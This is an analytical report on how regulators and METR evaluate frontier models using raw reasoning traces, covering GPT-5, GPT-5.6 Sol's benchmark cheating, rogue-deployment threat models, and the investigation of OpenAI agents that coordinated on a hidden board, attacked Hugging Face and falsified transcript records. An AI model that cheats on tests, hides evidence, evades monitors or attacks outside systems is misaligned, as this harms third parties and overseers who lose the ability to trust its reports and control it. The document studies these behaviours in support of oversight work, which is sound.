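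Drawing each sample separately from all the runs avoids this problem for the evaluation itself, because the sample then represents the whole set even if the runs influenced one another. It does not justify the same confidence about the model's later behaviour. If every run used the same faulty instructions, or the model recognised every run as a test, even a complete set of transcripts could be a poor guide to how it behaves with customers.

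### Judging the rule by its purpose

The drafters wanted the five samples "to facilitate independent interpretation of the model evaluation results" and an understanding of the risks. They did not present them as a way of estimating rates. Five samples are much better suited to the drafters' purpose than to estimating rates, because the faults that make a score misleading often affect a large share of runs.

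A reader can see from a handful of transcripts what the task looked like, whether the tools worked, whether the model refused to try and whether the scoring made sense. If a software bug spoils 30% of the runs, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five samples will contain it. Some of the misleading scores described earlier would probably have been easy to spot this way, such as Astra's in the test with hidden figures and GPT-5.1's in Han and colleagues' test.

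Five samples can also expose a grossly false score. If a model really passes a test 90% of the time, as its company reports, five random samples would include two or fewer passes less than 1% of the time. They would not reveal a smaller exaggeration or a scoring fault that affected a few percent of runs.

The five-sample minimum is therefore reasonable for helping readers interpret scores, provided the samples include whatever the scores depend on, which for a test of deception or sandbagging means the raw trace. Five clean samples are very weak evidence that a model does not misbehave, and a provider that used them for that purpose in its Model Report would be misusing the rule. The AI Office could correct this by routinely requesting 300 or 3,000 samples for the risks where rare behaviour matters most. Language models could do the first reading, and storage costs little, so the main obstacle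 would be the cost of running long agent tasks that many times.

### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on these models until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, it received information from developers and held technical dialogues with them. Since 2 August, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it has been able to request documents and information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

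The first formal requests followed within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates them to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set, sent to recipients the Commission did not name, covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

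OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact with the Commission about incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office sent the companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

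Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These subjects match the August requests on safety, so she may have meant those. She did not mention reasoning traces or samples, although questions about external evaluation could easily cover both.

Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Code's wording is broader. Signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, and to send a first report on a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. But this commitment is voluntary, and it may not help the Office if a court finds that the Act itself does not apply. The final incident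 report also needs to include only the company's own description of the outputs that led to the incident, not the transcripts.

If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A regulation on how these evaluations work has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An ordinary customer's API access would not be enough to study reasoning, so the Office would have to ask explicitly for readable traces. It could then choose the tasks, run them as often as needed and draw its own random sample.

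## METR's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with raw traces

METR has tested several closed models with readable traces, by agreement with their developers. OpenAI gives METR a private endpoint, an API address that returns the raw trace with the answer. METR sends the model its own tasks and can repeat them as often as time allows, so it doesn't depend on samples OpenAI picks. But it never receives the model's parameters, and it knows only what OpenAI tells it about the training. Some of what it learns is confidential under a non-disclosure agreement. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

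### What GPT-5's traces revealed

METR tested GPT-5-thinking over three weeks and published its report on 7 August 2025. It considered three dangers: that the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it could mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, and that it could keep itself running without human help. METR judged all three unlikely and expected them to remain so after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

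The judgement rested partly on GPT-5's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives METR's estimate as about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. An estimate this short is reassuring only if GPT-5 was trying to complete the tasks. A model that failed on purpose would produce the same failed programs as one that couldn't do the work, so METR looked in the traces for signs of sandbagging.

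An automated monitor based on o4-mini read 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If the monitor would have recognised every case, this result puts the 95% upper bound on sandbagging at about 0.4% of such runs, or about 0.8% if it would have recognised only half. METR's staff also read some traces and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested. In one run it correctly wrote that it was in the "well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge". In others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. It sometimes changed its approach based on the kind of evaluation it believed it was in, which METR could hardly have learned from the finished code. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that automated review of the traces found many cases of cheating.

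Apollo Research also had access to GPT-5's reasoning, though its query rate was limited. When it tested o1, it had no traces and could only ask the model to explain itself afterwards. GPT-5 acted covertly in about 4% of runs, half the rate of o3, and Apollo could see deceptive reasoning before these actions. In the traces, GPT-5 was also less likely to reason about being evaluated in the runs where it acted covertly, which suggests that it behaved better when it suspected a test. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 still schemed in many runs after considering that it might be in a test. Without the traces, Apollo would have seen only the lower rate of deception and had no reason to doubt the improvement.

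### What METR took on OpenAI's word

METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model, and OpenAI summarises its answers in the system card:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the capabilities METR was testing.
- OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces.
- The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training.
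- OpenAI knew of no particular reason why the traces should be less monitorable than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

The second answer matters most for interpreting the traces, because finding no talk of sandbagging in 789 traces would be weak evidence if OpenAI had penalised such talk in training. METR thought a model could fake its results undetected only with an unlikely leap in ability or a sudden fall in the faithfulness of its traces, and it used OpenAI's answers to rule out such a leap. The answers made METR much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations.

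METR could not check these assurances. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model it tested three months later, METR said it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances and was assuming they were true. Even an honest assurance could be wrong, because OpenAI could grade traces by accident, as it did with later models.

METR also pointed out that its evaluation came late. If it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because even before any public release, OpenAI's staff could use the model and thieves could steal its parameters.

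### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, which shows how little time an evaluator may have.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early version of the model |
| 5 November | METR receives an endpoint with visible traces and sends OpenAI its checklist |
| 7 November | METR receives a newer version, also with traces |
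| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI tells METR that the newer version is final |
| 12 November | OpenAI reports a bug that may have affected the results and suggests running the tests again |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR had about two days to collect its main results after the warning about the bug and before its first draft went to OpenAI. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days for most risks.

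The endpoint with traces also lacked "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company does not store what a customer sends and receives. An evaluator that uses an endpoint without it may have to let the developer keep a copy of its test tasks. METR examined visible traces in only 81 transcripts, though it did not cite data retention as a reason. It hoped to examine traces in all its main evaluations in future.

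A monitor based on GPT-5 read 51 of the transcripts and flagged seven for sandbagging. METR's staff then read those seven and judged them all false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR's staff read the other 30 transcripts in full. Even if the readers missed nothing, 81 clean transcripts would be compatible with sandbagging in up to about 3.6% of runs, and METR drew no confident conclusions from so small a sample.

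Those 30 transcripts do show that a trace can add information even when a model's score is perfect. They came from invented scenarios that tempt a model to do serious harm. In one, an executive who is about to delete the model is trapped, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max never took the harmful action, and neither had GPT-5 when METR ran it on the same scenarios without access to its traces. The traces let METR see that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had considered letting the executive die and decided against it, but METR could not tell whether GPT-5 had done the same.

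The traces of both models contained odd wording. For instance, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote that a stored solution to a programming problem might be invalid because of "code illusions". METR could still understand the traces, and the newer model seemed to use such wording slightly less often than GPT-5.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheating

OpenAI gave METR more for GPT-5.6 Sol, on which METR reported on 26 June 2026, before the model's general release:

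- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions, through the API;
- access to the model with its raw traces, also through the API;
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a programming agent;
- updated answers to the main questions in a questionnaire that METR had written for its Frontier Risk Report.

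METR could not reliably measure Sol's time horizon because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of its instructions may also affect how often models cheat.

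The estimate depends enormously on what one does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 2.7 hours (1.25 to 5.8) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Count them as successes | 3.8 hours | More than 270 hours |
| Discard them | Not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. To see why Sol's estimate jumps so far, take the curve that METR fits to a model's results. If t is the time a skilled person would need for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

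P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data, and b describes how quickly success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when a equals b ln t, so the time horizon is e^(a/b). Counting cheating on long tasks as success makes the model appear to do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones. That pushes b towards zero, and because b is in the denominator of an exponent, the horizon can grow from hours to weeks. Discarding the runs does not solve the problem, since it left METR with no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most.

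METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends more on OpenAI's evidence because METR's own measurement failed.

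Cheating in a benchmark doesn't show how a model behaves for customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in programming tasks the new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate for Sol at about one in 400 tasks drawn from the work of OpenAI employees. These cases included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

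### Why fewer faults could be worse news

METR mainly tested what Sol could do, not whether its aims matched its developers'. But METR had seen Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, some of which involved concealment. In at least one kind, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was nevertheless reassured that these faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It thought OpenAI would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematically trying to gain power or pretending to behave well during training. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model extensively, sharing the incidents and not training against the traces.

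METR then warned that it might become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer faults. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, and that a tester recognises the misbehaviour with probability d. The share of runs in which the tester sees a fault is

v = p × d

Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of runs and testers recognise 80% of the cases, so v is 1.6%. In its successor, testers see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of runs. The successor may misbehave in 0.25% of runs and be as easy to catch as before, which would be a great improvement. Or it may still misbehave in 2% of runs, with testers recognising only 10% of the cases. A tester who runs the finished model measures only v, so they can't tell which of these is true.

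The second outcome could happen without anyone intending it. When developers find a fault, they change the training to remove it and then check again. After several rounds, only the faults that the monitors miss remain. Developers would see fewer incidents with either outcome.

An evaluator can try to measure d by planting known faults. METR did this with artificial examples of sandbagging, and OpenAI did something similar when it told Astra to underperform. These tests help, but a model told to hide something may do so differently from one that learned in training to hide things. Better evidence would come from the training records, earlier versions of the model, and a full list of incidents with the changes OpenAI made after each one. METR concluded that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because establishing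 this requires "deep access to internal systems". It came closer to such access in July and August 2026, when it worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

METR's reassurance about Sol has a weak point too. Sol's overt cheating shows that OpenAI can catch overt cheating. The inference that OpenAI would also catch a subtler and more dangerous tendency assumes that the model would be equally clumsy about it, but a model might cheat openly because it has had little reason to hide cheating. Apollo's tests had already given some grounds for doubt. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might be recognising tests without saying so. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

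Monitors that read only a model's reasoning traces did worse on Astra, the next flagship, than on Sol. METR's list of its model evaluations does not include Astra.

### Who could decide what METR published

METR set out the terms of the Sol evaluation in a note at the top of its report and a long footnote:

- METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.
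- METR had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not be an approval of METR's conclusions about safety or risk.
- METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and no other changes that it considered problematic.
- METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information now public.
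- OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR therefore told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight" or as accountability the public could rely on. It defended the arrangement as a good way to try third-party evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report contains almost the same footnote.

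OpenAI's right to block publication would have mattered most for the traces. Because they are not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that could be supported only by quoting or describing them. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, and it let METR report the unflattering result that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. But readers see only the reports that OpenAI has approved, and an informal understanding gives METR little protection if a future finding is much more damaging.

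The redactions made to METR's GPT-5 report during review were fairly harmless. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong that they covered details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. But they left readers with less of the raw text and with a paraphrase of the assurances on which the argument depended.

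### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for a larger study that it published in May 2026, a month before the report on Sol. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw traces. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast their own research was progressing. Testing a company's internal models at regular intervals avoids the problem METR had with GPT-5, when a warning would have come too late to affect internal use.

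METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

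The traces contributed most to the question of whether a company would notice. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work. METR based this on several kinds of evidence:

- It tested the models without written reasoning on four benchmarks.
- It ran experiments on how misleading their traces could be.
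- It received information about the models' architecture, from which it concluded that none of them could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing.
- The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the traces to look legible.

The first two required access to the models, and anyone with the same access could repeat them. The last two depended on information from the companies. Together they make a stronger case than METR had for GPT-5, because the architecture limits what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, even if its traces do not reflect that reasoning entirely faithfully. METR added that the companies' monitors varied in quality and that agents might disable or fool them, as a METR researcher working inside Anthropic managed to do with modest effort.

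The finding applies to the models of early 2026. The range of tasks for which a model must write down its reasoning has narrowed, but Astra's results without written reasoning don't mean that it could plan a large rogue deployment without writing anything down.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 come from public documents and 18 from METR's own tests of the models that companies had shared. Companies contributed only two, anonymously. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its limits and used some deception, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every incident, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript.

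This sample is selected in a way that biases it for that conclusion, because an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the list. METR chose its own 18 cases in a quick review of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating, so their proportions do not give rates for the models either. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that the companies did not detect or report. It has published transcripts from its own tests, so readers can check at least those cases.

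The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the companies then decided what non-public information it could disclose. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It promised to tell readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this was a subjective judgement. It reported no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text, though the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

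Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice any time before it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but if another had withdrawn because it disliked its private report, the published findings would look better than the full set. METR also admits that it seldom contested redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, because it needs good relations with them. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment.

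METR's later agreements did not all give it more freedom to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers who worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

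## The Hugging Face investigation and its 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, an accident in one of OpenAI's tests led the company to show outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with their raw traces. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. There they organised themselves into what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as a sprawling hierarchy. Many had tasks they could not solve as instructed. They soon worked out how to get the hidden strings anyway, but wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined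 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's own investigation, for which it also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) writes that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and that the outside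 report was far more revealing.

### Seven questions

METR had published its own proposal for such an investigation on 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled METR's own, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was about the benchmark.

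| Question | Short answer in the report |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not intended for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve an ExploitGym task using only the weakness specified |
| What was the sequence of events? | The main message board began on 8 July and the attack on 11 July; most of the agents stopped on 12 July |
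| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted information about the scorer, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | They often reasoned about evading automated checks, but rarely about deceiving people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

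The traces mattered most for the question about reasoning. In July, The Decoder described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is rough, because the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully and the two motives overlap. An agent searching Hugging Face's files would have looked much the same with either motive, so without the traces the original explanation would probably have gone unchallenged.

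The agreement excluded several subjects, the first three of which had been on METR's list:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents had got into its systems;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned remedies.

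These exclusions also limited how fully the team could answer the agreed questions. For example, agents on the message board readily took assignments from other agents. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. The team could not investigate that explanation because training was out of scope.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the team could not examine either activity. Within the agreed period, the team saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the software store. For more than half of those 18 days, readers therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's statement that no critical steps were missing.

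### Three visits

OpenAI originally offered two days at its San Francisco offices and then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
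| 15 and 16 August | 1,196 from a new search, making about 1,300 in all | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. A sample selected this way could show how an attack proceeded, but not how many agents had taken part or what the others were doing. Oddly, the search returned less than a quarter as many transcripts as the later search for the message board's location alone, even though that location was one of its search terms. Perhaps OpenAI had required several signs at once or searched fewer runs.

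On 3 August, the team proposed collecting a broader set of data, but it was also willing to continue with what it had as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling everything would have taken substantially longer. Nine days later, after a test showed how much was missing, OpenAI offered a more complete set.

The new search returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, by either of the two models, that mentioned the location of the main message board. It found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. Since the combined total with the earlier set was about 1,300, roughly 180 of these must have been in both sets.

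A rate calculated from this set of transcripts describes nearly all the agents that used the board, but not all the agents in the test. The report gives the number of agents in the test only as "tens of thousands", and OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative detail. If there were 20,000 agents, about one in 17 joined the board. If there were 90,000, one in 75 did.

### Tracing messages to their authors

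The team could also use the message board to measure what was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI had copied the board separately, so a message on it proved that an agent had been active even if the team didn't have its transcript. The copy contained 1.2 million entries but just over 70,000 distinct messages and files, because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each.

The test took three steps:

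1. Draw 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out pieces of files.
2. Search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each message.
3. Use the share of messages with an author in the set to estimate how much of the activity the set contains.

Of the first 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The team traced only three of them to authors among its 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to their authors.

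The margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n messages is usually calculated as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 25% of 300, the margin of error is about 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 20% to 30%. The formula is unreliable for very small samples. With three messages out of 15, it gives a lower limit slightly below zero. An exact calculation instead finds which true shares would make the observed result very unlikely. If only 4% of the messages had authors in the set, the chance of finding three or more in a sample of 15 would be about 2.5%. If 48% did, the chance of finding three or fewer would be equally small.

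| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early set, the team's search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| Early set, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Early set, OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, author identified | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |

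The team could not tell from its own figure whether it had a twentieth of the attack or nearly half. It was still right to warn that most of the activity was probably missing, as OpenAI's larger sample confirmed.

These intervals allow only for chance in drawing the messages. They ignore the possibility that an author was in the set and the search failed to find it. If c is the share of messages whose authors are in the set, and h is the chance that a search finds an author who is there, the share traced is on average

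c × h

The team and OpenAI tried to trace who wrote the same 15 messages, so sampling does not explain why the team found three authors and OpenAI found six. The team's search found at most half of the authors it could have found. OpenAI's larger check also missed some, and the company put the true share at roughly 30%. Six out of 15 is compatible with that estimate, because if the true share was 30%, a perfect search of 15 messages would trace six or more about 28% of the time.

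For the final set, the researchers told an AI system to search exhaustively and to try other methods if the search failed. It located the exact action behind 93 of 100 new messages. For another six, it identified the agent but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. (The report's detailed breakdown lists seven such messages, perhaps because it counts one sent by a background script twice.) The system found no author for the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is a fair best estimate, though the sample alone does not quite rule out a share of 95%.

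The test counts messages rather than agents, so a coordinator that posts often is counted many times, while an agent that read the board but never wrote on it is not counted. The test also cannot detect activity that left no trace on the board, including any message an agent deleted.

### What appeared only with the fuller data

A set with 30% of the messages might seem large enough to show roughly what happened. It is much less useful for reconstructing joint projects, because an idea often passed through several agents. If a set contains a share c of the agents and chance decides which ones, the probability that it contains all k agents in a chain is

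cᵏ

With four agents, the chance that the set contains all of them is 0.8% if it covers 30% of agents and 81% if it covers 95%. At least four agents contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. One found working credentials and then a way to extract data, a second confirmed the method and shared it, a third began to organise the work, and a fourth got much deeper access. OpenAI had selected the early transcripts for signs of intrusion, so they may have covered this chain better than a random sample would. There is no reason to expect the same for the other projects.

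With the nearly complete set, the team could find the writer and readers of almost any message, then sort the messages by project and work out how each project had developed. It also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of some joint plan, as the researchers had thought. That agent had taken over the research of the board's founder, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra says that the team understood the agents' complex organisation only on its last day at OpenAI.

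The team also discovered the falsified records during this visit. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. The 285 early transcripts very likely contained falsifications too, but an earlier AI search for deception had failed to find them, so missing data probably does not explain the late discovery. At a rate of 7%, about 20 of the 285 would have contained falsifications, and the chance of having none would have been about one in a billion. This is only a rough guide, because the early set was not random.

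### What remained missing

The team could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not test whether impossible tasks caused the cheating by giving the same model solvable ones and comparing the results, and had to argue from the sequence of events instead. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had such tasks. Impossible tasks are a convincing explanation for the cheating, but it is still unknown how often the model would have cheated on solvable ones.

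The researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They could ask for data, and OpenAI's staff retrieved it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

Most of the transcripts were missing small pieces. The agents' containers sometimes reset and lost recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. Nearly all of the agents were in the set, but because of these gaps the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files through an outside service, though this seems to have been a small part of the total. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the computers that hosted it and could have altered or deleted messages. The researchers found failed attempts to do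 so but no successful ones, and thought it unlikely that the copy had changed much.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of a run, but none for individual actions. The team estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. The team tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The test favoured stretches where known times were close together. The team warns that some estimates elsewhere, particularly near the start or end of a transcript, may be off by hours, so the order of events there is uncertain.

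The falsified records could have been a much more serious problem, but all those the team found were small, obvious tests. It saw no agent use the method to hide something larger or successfully change its record afterwards. The team might have missed skilful falsifications, but it argues that if there were any, it would have expected to find some of middling skill too, and it found none.

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but a search found no evidence that any had manipulated their reasoning traces to fool the scorer. Agents apparently assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they may have learned this because OpenAI tries not to train on traces. This supports OpenAI's old argument for keeping traces free of training pressure. An auditor who had only the commands and results would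 have been relying on the part of the record that agents wanted to falsify, and would not have seen them discuss doing so.

### A participant as the main reader

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Even if each transcript had been only one million tokens long, reading all 1,300 would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

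The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied free credits for this, of which the researchers estimate they used about $400,000, and raised the permitted speed from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also switched off filters that had at first blocked work on cyberattacks. The process had several stages:

1. Sol read all the transcripts in sections and searched them for one kind of behaviour, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to warn people. The team ran 12 such searches on the full set.
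2. For each relevant passage, Sol explained what was happening and scored its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another Sol agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote an analysis.
4. The researchers read the analysis and checked selected passages by hand.

The last stage was the bottleneck because Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team didn't have time to read much of what some searches found. Main findings, such as the counts of 700 attackers and 96 falsified transcripts, come from Sol's classifications.

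Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its search for falsified records missed those of the agent that had founded the board. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. The share of agents interested in tampering was at least 20% in the final search, but around 50% in earlier estimates with looser criteria.

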